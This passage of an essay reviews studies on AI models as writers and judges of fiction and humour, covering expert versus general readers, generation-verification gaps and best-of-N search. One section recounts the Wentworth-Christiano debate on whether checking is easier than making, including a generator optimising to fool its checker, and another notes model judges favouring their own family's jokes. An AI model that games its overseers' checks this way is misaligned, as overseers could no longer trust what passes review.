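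For the later round, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each excerpt. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it further to produce the author's original excerpts from the summaries. They left the test passages out of the training, so the model could not simply have memorised them.

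The experts now chose the machine's passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, and the general readers chose it 70% and 80% of the time. In the Tulathimutte example, the fine-tuned model described the replies to the man's email as "a turbocharged Like button", and all three experts preferred its version to the human passage that had earlier beaten GPT-4o's.

The study's headline odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than these shares do. Each one divides the odds of choosing the machine's passage by the odds of choosing the human's, which squares the ordinary odds. The experts chose the machine's passage 58% of the time, or about 1.4 times as often as the human one, but the odds ratio is 1.87.

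These models were trained directly on good works, without verdicts in the form of ratings, rejected drafts or a reward model. Their improvement, as rated by experts, was far larger than any achieved with a judge in the studies described so far. An author's output did not have to be large. Tulathimutte had published only two books, and across the 30 authors the amount of text had no detectable relation to how often readers preferred the machine's writing.

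Verdicts still entered through the selection of books and authors. Editors had chosen to publish these books, juries had given many of the authors prizes, and doctoral students in English literature had selected the authors for the study. A collection of admired works already reflects a great deal of human judgment about what to leave out.

The result also has limits. The task was to imitate an author, which suits a model trained on that author's books better than a young writer with 20 excerpts and a style of their own. The experts also did not see entirely raw output, because Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the fine-tuned passages through GPT-4o again to repair grammar and inconsistencies, and generated a new passage in the rare cases where the first copied the author's text or left out part of the summary.

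### What a pooled judge would reward

Someone training a judge might simply put all the readers' choices into one dataset. The outcome would then depend on how many experts happened to be in it. If experts supply a share $w$ of the judgments, the pooled share choosing the machine's passage is

$$0.273\,w + 0.574\,(1-w)$$

which equals one half when $w$ is about 0.25. With fewer experts than that, the pool prefers the machine's prose, and with more it prefers the human's. A quarter is enough because the experts leaned 23 points towards the human passages, while the general readers leaned only 7 points the other way.

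The point at which the verdict flips is very different for different models, as the shares reported by Chakrabarty and colleagues show:

| Writer of the machine's passage | Chosen by experts | Chosen by general readers | Share of experts that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 19% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 43% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 19% | 50% | 1% |
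| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | none |

In the study, 3 of the 22 readers of each prompted pair (about 14%) were experts. Across all their judgments, the readers chose the machine's passage 53% of the time. A judge trained on these pooled judgments to give each text a single score would learn to rate the machine's prose slightly higher. It would mostly reward whatever general readers liked, which Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect was grammar, clarity and flow. The overwrought similes and self-explaining endings that put off the experts would barely lower a text's score, so training a generator against this judge would do little to discourage them.

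Pooling judgments can also obscure whose preferences a result reflects. Chakrabarty and colleagues state that readers preferred the fine-tuned model's writing for 28 of the 30 authors. General readers supplied 63 of the 72 judgments on each author, so this result mainly reflects their preferences. Experts supplied the other nine, which are too few to show for how many of the 28 authors they shared that preference.

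A simple remedy is to record who gave each verdict and let the judge use that information. For the prompted pairs, a judge given only the source of each passage can match 53% of individual choices by always picking the machine's. If it is also given the reader's group, it can pick the human's passage for experts and the machine's for everyone else, which raises the figure to 59%. Whoever trains the generator then has to decide openly which group to please. The fine-tuned models are an encouraging case because both groups preferred their prose, so no mixture of the two would reverse the verdict.

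### The limit that disagreement sets

Readers also disagreed within each group, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. If 60% of readers prefer one passage and 40% prefer the other, even a judge that knows the exact split but must pick one passage can do no better than pick the majority's choice, which matches a randomly chosen reader 60% of the time. The limit for a whole test is the average majority share across all the pairs.

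The study's agreement statistics give a rough idea of where that ceiling lies. Chakrabarty and colleagues report Fleiss' kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is how often two readers of the same pair agree and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. For the quality of the prompted passages, kappa was 0.41 among the experts and only 0.08 among the general readers. If the study coded each choice as "machine" or "human", two general readers would agree by chance 51% of the time and actually agreed about 55% of the time. Two experts agreed about 77% of the time, against 60% by chance.

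However readers split on individual pairs, the best possible accuracy lies between $P$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2P-1}\right)$. It is highest when every pair divides the readers in the same proportion, and lowest when readers are unanimous about some pairs and evenly divided over the rest. The ceiling is therefore between 55% and 66% for predicting a general reader's choice, and between 77% and 86% for predicting an expert's. A judge with 65% accuracy would be nearly perfect at predicting general readers' choices but poor at predicting experts' choices.

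The ceiling is higher if the judge predicts a majority vote instead of one person's choice. When 66% of readers prefer a passage, most of a panel of 19 will choose it more than nine times in ten. The LitBench judge scored 56.4% on machine-written stories by predicting individual readers' choices, so the lower ceiling applies to it. If those readers agreed as little as the general readers here did, no judge could have scored above 66%. The 56.4% would then be better than it first appears, at about two-fifths of the possible improvement on guessing.

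How much the ceiling matters for producing good work depends on why readers disagree. If some were careless, asking more people about each pair will uncover a shared preference. If their tastes really differ, asking more people will only measure the division more precisely, and a generator trained on the average will keep disappointing the minority. Chakrabarty and colleagues made readers defend each choice in two or three sentences, and screened out people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI write their reasons. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain all the disagreement, though many pairs may have been close to a tie. Asking the same readers again some weeks later would help separate these explanations, because readers whose tastes really differ should make the same choices again.

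### Whether experts have the better claim

David Hume made the classic case for experts in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). He accepts that tastes differ but thinks some verdicts are absurd, such as ranking the minor poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal. He proposes as the standard the joint verdict of critics who have good sense, fine perception, long practice, experience of comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice.

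Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one tastes a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The experts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues behaved rather like the two tasters. One objected to the spaghetti, another to a simile about tarot cards, and a third to both, and the text did contain both. The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, as one would expect if they were detecting something real.

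But the analogy fails because looking in the barrel settled whether it held a key, while looking at a passage shows only that it contains a spaghetti simile, not whether the simile is a fault. Agreement doesn't settle this either, because people who have attended similar programmes may have learned the same preferences there. Hume's definition has a related problem, because identifying the qualified critics seems to require already knowing which works are good.

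These experts may also have been prejudiced. The more likely an AI-detection program rated a prompted passage to be machine-written, the less the experts liked it, and this pattern disappeared with the fine-tuned models. Perhaps the experts had learned to recognise machine prose and marked it down for being machine-made. Or they may have disliked the clichés and purple prose typical of it, which is the kind of judgment Hume wanted. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between detection and preference, leaving most of it unexplained.

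Practice has a drawback that Hume underrated. Harry Stafford, who reviewed films throughout the 1990s, wrote in a comment on Follows's analysis that seeing nearly every new release had worn him out. He had dismissed perfectly good films because critics like him "had seen too much and seen better". A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten suspected that art critics who admire Paul Klee's unsettling drawing *Angelus Novus* had seen so much beauty that they could no longer feel it. Another reader replied that children would happily live on chocolate bars and pink lemonade, but an adult given nothing else would soon ask for onions and garlic. On this view, experience changes what people need from a work, and neither the newcomer nor the veteran is mistaken.

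Most books and films are made for ordinary readers and viewers, who can hardly be wrong about whether they enjoyed one. That seems a good reason to use popular verdicts as a measure of enjoyment. It is a weaker reason to train a judge on ordinary readers' quick choices between short passages, because the general readers barely agreed with one another on those. A large sample can measure a slight preference very precisely, but it doesn't make the preference stronger.

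Hume also judged works by whether they lasted. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, after fashions and local prejudices had changed. If Hume is right, the best critics notice early what other people will still admire long afterwards. Researchers could check this for older books by testing whether reviews or sales from, say, 1950 better predict what people read and value today. If reviews do, even someone who cares only about pleasing ordinary readers has a reason to train the judge on experts.

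## Whether one model judges as well as it writes

Testing claim (a), that a model which judges writing well will also write well when asked, requires first deciding whose verdict counts. It then requires measuring both abilities in the same model, which few studies do, and putting them on a common scale. A judge's accuracy on pairs of stories and a writer's share of wins against human authors are both percentages, but 78% on the first can't be compared with 56% on the second.

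### Judging and writing on one scale

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, get round this by measuring how much a judge would improve a generator's output. Let $J(f)$ be the average true quality of what generator $f$ writes. A judge $g$ gives each response $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Filtering by the judge produces a new distribution of responses:

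$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y \mid x) \;\propto\; f(y \mid x)\, w(\hat u_g(x,y))$$

The generation-verification gap is the gain in average quality:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, this is how much the model gains by filtering its own drafts.

Suppose 30% of the endings a model writes are good. As a judge, it passes 80% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones. Out of 100 endings, it passes 24 good and 28 bad, so 46% of those it passes are good, a gap of 16 points over the original 30%. If it passed good and bad endings at the same rate, the gap would be zero. If it favored its own clichés and passed 40% of the good endings and 80% of the bad, only 18% of those it passed would be good, and the gap would be negative.

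If the same judge screens 100 endings from a better writer, 90 of them good, it passes 72 good endings and 4 bad ones. The gap shrinks to about 5 points, though the judging is no worse. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gap by the share of the writer's endings that are bad. The relative gap is 23% for the weaker writer and 47% for the stronger one.

A large gap between how well a model judges and how well it writes is a problem for claim (a), because the model recognises quality it does not reliably produce, whereas claim (b) requires a gap.

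Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems, where quality means a correct final answer. Each model wrote 128 answers to a problem and then judged them. Small models such as Llama 2 7B gained nothing from nearly every method of judging, even though they solved some of the problems. When the models reasoned before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew with the computation used to train them. Models that solved more problems did not reliably have larger gaps, but this is only weak evidence against (a), because the gap shrinks automatically as a model's answers improve.

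Stories have no answer key, so researchers would have to show people both filtered and unfiltered stories to measure the gap for fiction. Fein and colleagues did not do this.

### Ahead of people at writing, behind them at choosing

A few years ago, models seemed to have the opposite problem. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen datasets covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summaries and common sense. In one version of each task, the model wrote an answer and crowd workers marked it right or wrong. In the other, the model tried to pick the right answer from a list. The workers also picked from the lists and marked answers written by people.

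On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at picking them. Both models did so on 7 of the 10. West and colleagues also describe a story by GPT-4 in which three friends build a house after years of "sketching designs". When asked about the story, GPT-4 said the friends had sketched only one design.

West and colleagues compared models with people at each task, so their result is consistent with models judging better than they write. Suppose people write an acceptable summary 80% of the time and pick the right one 95% of the time, while a model scores 85% and 88%. The model writes better than people and picks worse than they do, but it still picks better than it writes.

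More important for claim (a), the two abilities were less closely linked in GPT-4 than in people. A person who is good at choosing answers to some type of question can probably write good ones too, but this was less likely to be true of GPT-4. Its accuracy in choosing also depended heavily on the wrong options. On one set of summaries, it chose correctly every time when the wrong options were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong.

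These results are for models that developers replaced long ago, and the tasks had right answers, so they did not test whether a model can tell a good answer from a merely acceptable one. The study's image results have no bearing on (a), because Midjourney made the pictures and other models chose among them, and one model's skill is not evidence of another's.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

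Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tracked the gap as it emerged during training. They trained eight open models on paraphrases of invented facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Throughout, they asked each model to name the cure, and separately asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure.

Every model learned to confirm the facts before it could produce them, and with more training the gap usually closed. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answer collapsed, while the ability to recognise it declined slowly. When the team rewrote the training sentences with a different cure, the models began to name the new one but still accepted the old one as well. Similarly, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could often recognise stock prices, basketball scores and lottery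 numbers that they could not supply, especially when the data was older or less widely published.

Part of the explanation is that a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so weak knowledge of the fact is enough for the model to favor the right one. To name the cure, the model has to pick one word from its whole vocabulary.

Davidson and colleagues distinguish this factual gap from two others. In a computational gap, checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with many puzzles. Their example of an aesthetic gap is that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to match it. They tested only the factual kind, and there is reason to doubt that the result applies to judgments of taste. An invented cure has one right name, which either was or wasn't in the model's training data. A good new story has no original for the model to remember,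 and many different stories would do. Familiarity, which helps a model recognise a fact, would also lead it to favour clichés when judging fiction.

### Whether checking is easier than making

Many people believe that checking is generally easier than making, and two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, have argued about this at length. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth suggests that much of their disagreement about AI stems from this belief. If solutions are generally easy to check, people can safely delegate much of their work.

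Wentworth thinks the belief that checking is easier than solving rests on a biased sample. Computer scientists tend to have in mind problems in the class NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Checking will look easier than solving among problems selected for being easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

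In a comment, Christiano replied that the intuition comes from everyday life, where reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. He compared Wentworth's example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is very hard to confirm that a pile of 6.0000001 inches is tall enough, but the customer can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who receives a program that may or may not stop can ask for a clearer one.

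Wentworth answered that sending things back helps less when the maker is searching for something that will fool the checker. He added that reviewing looks easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that few would feel competent if a missed error meant death. Christiano replied that nobody would dare to write papers on those terms either. He also argued that even a flaw that was hard to find is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out.

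Christiano's rule resembles how a magazine editor chooses stories. An editor only needs to find enough clearly good stories, not rank every submission correctly. That should work for a learned judge too, provided the generator sometimes writes clearly good ones. But an editor following this rule would reject strange or demanding work along with bad work.

His point about flaws holds for only some faults in fiction. Once someone points out that a character who died in chapter two is at dinner in chapter five, any reader can confirm it, but readers can't confirm in the same way that GPT-4o's spaghetti simile was a fault.

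Wentworth's example has a counterpart in writing, where a writer can keep to scenes they know how to handle but a judge must deal with whatever arrives. This may be part of why GPT-4 could write acceptable answers yet fail at choosing between answers when West and colleagues made the wrong options difficult. Wentworth's worry about a maker who wants to fool the checker matters less for a generator that has never seen the judge's scores than for one trained on them.

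### The same models as writers and as judges

If training makes a model's prose more predictable, it might also make the model prefer predictable prose when judging. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested this in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* on two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, with about 7 billion parameters per model. Both families' developers had released copies from successive stages of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers ranked by preference. OLMo-2 also has a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

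Each of the seven copies wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, one of them about the last phone call ever made. To measure how predictable a story was, Nik Khah and Bahreini had another model read it and averaged that model's surprise over the $T$ tokens (words or parts of words) in the story:

$$s = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

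In the comparison of writers, each family's base model scored the other family's stories, so no model scored its own prose. The score for Zephyr's stories fell from 2.105 at the base stage to 1.581 after SFT, so the typical probability of the next token rose from about 12% to 21%. The score stayed near 1.581 after DPO. OLMo-2's score fell by 7% to 9%.

Every copy also judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. A base model can't follow instructions reliably, so Nik Khah and Bahreini did not ask for a written verdict. They showed each pair in both orders and read off the probability that the next token would be A or B. They then fitted

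$$p_x = a + b\,(s_x - s_y) + c\,(\log \ell_x - \log \ell_y)$$

where $p_x$ is the probability of choosing story $x$ over story $y$, and $\ell$ is a story's length. For this calculation, the surprise scores came from the base model of the family that wrote the stories, so that model scored some of its own prose. A negative $b$ means that the judge favours the more predictable of two equally long stories. If training had given the judges a taste for predictable writing, $b$ would have become more negative from stage to stage. For the question of which story was better, it was:

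| Stage of training | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| SFT | −0.048 | +0.023 |
| DPO | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.069 | no such stage |

OLMo-2's judge moved slightly in the expected direction. The stories in an average pair differed in surprise by 0.40, so the change in $b$ from −0.057 to −0.069 makes the judge about half a percentage point more likely to choose the more predictable one. Zephyr's judge moved the other way, but that result depended on which model supplied the surprise scores. When Nik Khah and Bahreini took the scores from the base model of the judge's own family instead, Zephyr's $b$ went from about zero at the base stage to −0.016 after DPO, a slight move towards predictable stories. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini put the upper limit on the shift at about 5 percentage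 points for the pairs that differed most. For an average pair the limit is 2.7 points. OLMo-2's base judge favoured predictable stories by only about that much, so training could have doubled the preference without their detecting it.

The comparison is also confounded because the two stories in a pair came from different stages, and later stories were more predictable but also different in other ways. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to avoid this by generating both stories with the final Zephyr model. Asking it for an improbable story produced stories about apocalypses and last calls, which were no less predictable than its usual stories. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense, such as one in which a map shows a river that turns out not to have existed for centuries.

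The two researchers read eight pairs of stories blind and judged the more predictable story better in six of them. A judge that also prefers predictable stories might be right. If the most surprising stories are the broken ones, surprise is a poor measure of originality.

Some of the judges had worse problems than preferring predictable text. As a check of competence, each one compared intact stories with the same words in random order. Every copy chose the intact story at least 88% of the time when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models still passed, but every trained copy failed. Most of the trained copies tended to answer A whichever text came first, and Zephyr's SFT model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. None of the judges could reliably tell a story that fitted the prompt from one that answered a different prompt, choosing the right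 story only 50% to 70% of the time.

The experiment is better evidence about claim (a) than most, because the same models wrote and judged. Training changed their prose a good deal but left this part of their taste roughly unchanged, so one ability can change without the other. But people rated none of the stories in the main study, so it can't show whether the copies that judged best also wrote best. Models of this size may also be a poor guide to much larger ones.

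### Ranking cartoon captions and writing them

Humour allows a closer comparison because one contest provides human verdicts for testing both judging and writing. Every week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in more than 6,000 suggestions. Other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and these ratings determine the captions' ranking. In *Humor in AI*, Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) collected over 250 million of these ratings for 2.2 million captions.

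Jack Hessel and colleagues had already turned the contest into a test for models in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022). The easiest task was to pick a cartoon's caption from five options. In one cartoon, a giant amoeba occupies an airline seat, and the right caption is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." The best model that worked from the image scored 62%, and people scored 94%. The harder tasks were to tell a finalist from a non-finalist and to explain the joke.

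Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, set out to bring a model up to expert level at ranking. They gave GPT-4o a written description of each cartoon and two captions, one from the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th. They corrected errors in the descriptions and added explanations of the jokes by another model, o1-preview. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs ranked by the contest's voters. They also tested it on closer pairs, with one caption ranked in the 30s and the other in the low 300s. Five experts from the world of the contest judged similar pairs:

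| Judge | Top ten or about 1,000th | 30s or low 300s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 82% | 63% |
| Experts, on average | 78% | 62% |
| Experts, by majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Bob Mankoff, best of the experts | 85% | 68% |

"Expert level" is a fair description. It is slightly loose because the experts judged only 50 pairs of each kind and saw the cartoons themselves rather than descriptions of them.

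The source of the improvement matters more for claim (a). The large gain came from the voters' choices. Explanations from o1-preview raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only a few points, even though an expert found that more than 85% of them captured the joke. Telling GPT-4o to judge as Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, made no difference. Apparently GPT-4o could mostly understand the jokes but didn't know what this audience finds funny. A writer needs to know that too, but also has to think of the joke.

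In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to work out what is incongruous in a cartoon before choosing a caption. It ranked 76.1% of caption pairs correctly, more than non-experts did. That is lower than the 82% above, but the pairs were different. Vural and colleagues treat caption writing as a separate problem, and neither they nor Zhou and colleagues had their improved judge write captions.

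The evidence on writing comes from other experiments. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that captions by GPT-4 and Claude fell short of the best human contestants'. In *On the Wings of Imagination*, Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported much better results with a system called HOMER, which looks for something incongruous in the cartoon, builds chains of associations from it, and then writes a caption. For a cartoon of a meeting where everyone has a gigantic coffee cup, the chain ran from coffee to milk to a cow. HOMER wrote "HR says we can expense a cow now", and a human contestant wrote "Could you please pass me a cow?"

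HOMER's captions won 66% of comparisons with top-ten human captions when its underlying model was GPT-4o, but only 24% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 10% with LLaVA-1.5.

The 66% probably flatters HOMER. Against captions ranked around 1,000th, it won 76% of the time, only ten points more. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an evaluator who gave both results would prefer a top-ten caption to a 1,000th-ranked one only about 62% of the time:

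$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{0.763}{0.237} - \log\frac{0.664}{0.336}\right) \approx 0.62$$

The contest's voters ranked those captions hundreds of places apart, and Zhou and colleagues' experts distinguished them 78% of the time. An evaluator that barely separates the best human captions from mediocre ones can't establish that a machine's captions are better than the best human ones. The calculation is rough because it treats all cartoons alike.

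GPT-4o has therefore been tested as both a judge and a writer, but the two results can't be combined to test (a). Zhou and colleagues scored its judgments against those of the contest's voters. Shang and colleagues scored the writing of a system that added a good deal to GPT-4o, and they used a different standard.

In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine models write jokes and two models judge them. One of the judges, Llama 3.3 70B, was also a contestant. When they tested candidate judges, Ajayi and Mitra found that none was reliable on humour by default and that some favoured jokes by models from their own family. They chose judges that passed their checks and made each one analyse a joke's mechanism before deciding. The two judges' final rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.889, which means they disagreed about the order of only 2 of the 36 pairs of models. But two judges that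 made the same mistakes would also agree, and a ranking that depends on model judges can't show whether good judges of jokes write jokes that people find funny.

A model that filters its own drafts must also judge machine-written text accurately, which may be harder. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven models' ratings with those of five people on 200 short Persian literary texts. The models' ratings of overall creativity correlated with people's at an average of 0.34 for human-written texts and 0.20 for texts by GPT-3.5. For originality, the average was about 0.40 for both. GPT-3.5 was not among the judges, so the drop in the creativity correlation does not show how well any model judges its own work. The drop resembles the one Fein and colleagues found with their judge.

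Researchers could test claim (a) directly with existing tools. GPT-4o ranks captions with 67% accuracy before fine-tuning and 82% after. Both versions could write captions for the same new cartoons, and the contest's voters could rate them without knowing which version wrote which. Training a model to answer only A or B might damage its writing for reasons unrelated to taste, so the fine-tuning should include some ordinary writing. If the fine-tuned model's captions were funnier, that would be good evidence that learning to judge helps a model write. If they were not, the fine-tuned model could still help by choosing among GPT-4o's drafts, as Zhou and colleagues propose.

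## Searching for good work with a judge

Someone asked Steven Rudich, a complexity theorist at Carnegie Mellon, why he thought that P and NP were different. He replied: "I can recognize great music but I can't create great music." Lance Fortnow tells the story in *P=NP and the Arts* (2005), on the blog Computational Complexity. Rudich couldn't search for great music by listening to a million candidate symphonies. Claim (b) is about systems that can search this way, with a generator writing the candidates and a judge evaluating them. Even when the judge is almost never wrong, the search's success also depends on the generator.

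P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check that quickly. With a big jigsaw puzzle, for example, anyone can see whether the pieces fit, but there are far too many arrangements to try them all. If P equalled NP, a general method would find the right arrangement without trying them all. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

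The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in the blog post *Reasons to believe* that if P equalled NP, "everyone who could appreciate a symphony would be Mozart". A reply under the post concedes that Mozart is "a tougher sell" than the mathematician Gauss. Aaronson was more careful in his chapter of *Open Problems in Mathematics*, edited by Nash and Rassias (2016), where he says that P = NP would automate only the kind of creativity whose results a program can quickly check. A computer could then write plays as good as Shakespeare's if somebody could first program it to recognise such plays. A fast algorithm might help with the recognising too, by fitting a neural network to the preferences of hundreds of experts, but Aaronson says that how well the network would perform is an empirical question outside mathematics.

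If P and NP differ, no fast method solves every problem in NP, but a fast method may still solve the ones people care about. The theory therefore doesn't rule out a machine that composes great music. We still wouldn't have such a machine if someone proved that P equals NP.

### What the judge supplies and what the generator supplies

Fortnow doubted that even P = NP would produce new Shakespeare plays. A fast algorithm might find a small program that outputs the known plays and others like them, but he thought such a program could "only extrapolate from his known works" and would lack the new ideas that Shakespeare put into each play. A commenter who signed as Boaz suggested instead learning the procedure that Rudich uses to appreciate music, then searching for pieces that satisfy it.

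The two proposals correspond to different parts of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{work} \mid \text{good}) \;\propto\; P(\text{good} \mid \text{work}) \times P(\text{work})$$

The left side is the distribution of good works, which a searcher wants to sample from. $P(\text{good} \mid \text{work})$ is the judge's estimate that a work is good, and $P(\text{work})$ is the probability that the generator writes it. Fortnow's program has only $P(\text{work})$, so it would imitate Shakespeare's weaker plays as readily as his best. Another commenter remarked that nobody would much care about a computer that could write *Titus Andronicus*. Boaz's program has only $P(\text{good} \mid \text{work})$.

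Suppose a generator gives 98% of its stories a conventional ending and 2% a bold one, and a perfect judge rates 10% of the conventional endings and 60% of the bold ones as good. Then 9.8% of all the stories have good conventional endings and 1.2% have good bold ones. Keeping only the good endings raises the share of bold ones from 2% to about 11%, but most are still conventional because the generator writes so few bold ones.

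This answers part of Fortnow's objection. A program fitted to known plays gives most of its probability to similar plays, but it may give a little to unusual ones, and a judge can find those.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product for language models. The target is the original model's distribution multiplied by a factor $\tau(x,y)$ that depends on the judge's score. If $\tau = \exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift from the original model is penalized, the product is also the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. So this form of training against a judge and searching with one both start from the original model and the judge's score.

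### How many drafts a search needs

If each draft is good with probability $p$, a searcher needs $1/p$ drafts on average to get a good one. The chance of at least one good draft among $N$ is $1-(1-p)^N$. When one draft in a thousand is good, a thousand drafts give a 63% chance of success and three thousand give 95%. A perfect judge doesn't change these numbers, since it can only identify a good draft after it has been written.

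Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed when the reward is exact. They compare a model $\hat\pi$ with a better source of responses $\pi$:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = P_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of the better source's responses that the model is at least $N$ times less likely to produce than the source is. A low share means good coverage. If the better source is a great novelist and the share is 30%, a search with $N$ drafts can't reach roughly 30% of what the novelist would write.

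A model's skill at predicting text is an unreliable guide to this number. Chen and colleagues found that, on a graph puzzle, a model's average fit to the training data kept improving while its coverage sometimes got worse. The average can improve because the model gets better at common responses, but a search depends on rare ones.

Average success rates can mislead in a similar way. Iyengar (2026) reports in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama 3 8B solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts per problem would solve 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model, Gemma 7B, was likely to help less than one might hope, because the two models tended to fail on the same problems (their success rates had a correlation of 0.80). The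 same could easily happen with fiction. If a generator writes good ghost stories half the time but almost never writes a good comedy, its average is respectable, but a search for a good comedy would probably fail.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, studied what happens when a model acts as its own judge. They call the process sharpening, because it concentrates the model's probability on responses that the model scores highly. In the version they analyse most closely, the score is the probability that the model gives to the whole response. A model can easily calculate this for any given response, but finding the one with the highest probability can be very hard, so even this simple score contains information that the model can't readily use when generating.

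The number of samples that sharpening needs depends on a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $y^\star(x)$ is the top-scoring response to prompt $x$, so the coefficient is the average of $1/p$ over prompts. Hard prompts dominate this average. If $p$ is 0.5 for one prompt and 0.001 for another, the average of $1/p$ is 501, far more than the four drafts suggested by the average $p$ of about 0.25. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method that only draws responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples at least roughly proportional to this coefficient.

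In experiments, they drew 50 responses per prompt from each of several small models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept the most probable one. This beat a single random response for every combination of model and task, and the gains usually levelled off after 10 or 20 responses. They then trained a few models on their own selected responses. On MATH, this raised Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy by a relative 19% over its usual way of answering.

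The models' own probabilities worked as a judge here because correct answers tended to be more probable than wrong ones. This is much less likely to be true of fiction. A model's most probable story is presumably close to its most clichéd one, so sharpening by probability would remove the drafts that a reader might find original. Another form of self-judging, such as prompting the model to rate its own story, could do better, but only to the extent that its ratings match readers' verdicts.

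Huang and colleagues show that a learner that explores deliberately can sometimes avoid the $1/p$ rule and do without coverage, if the models it considers have enough structure. In their example, a response's score depends on a limited number $d$ of known features. The learner can use the scores of mediocre responses to find out how each feature affects the score, then work out what the best response looks like before drawing it. The number of samples needed grows with $d$ instead of $1/p$, and can be exponentially smaller.

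Writers do something similar when they revise. A novelist uses the faults of each draft to decide what to try next, so a good reviser should need fewer than the $1/p$ drafts that blind search takes on average. How many fewer depends on whether the judge's verdicts on weak drafts help the writer find strong ones. The proof requires quality to depend on a short list of known features, which is doubtful for literary quality.

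### When good drafts are rare

Blind search gets into more trouble if the judge makes even occasional mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts every good draft and only 0.1% of bad ones. By the standards of the judges described so far, that is fantastically accurate. The share of accepted drafts that are good is

$$\frac{p}{p + 0.001\,(1-p)}$$

| Good drafts from the generator | Accepted per million drafts | Good among those accepted |
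|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 1,001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a thousand | about 1,999 | 50% |
| 1 in a hundred | about 10,990 | 91% |

The judge is the same in every row. With the weakest generator, a million drafts include one good draft on average. The judge accepts it along with about a thousand bad ones, so an accepted draft picked at random is almost certainly bad.

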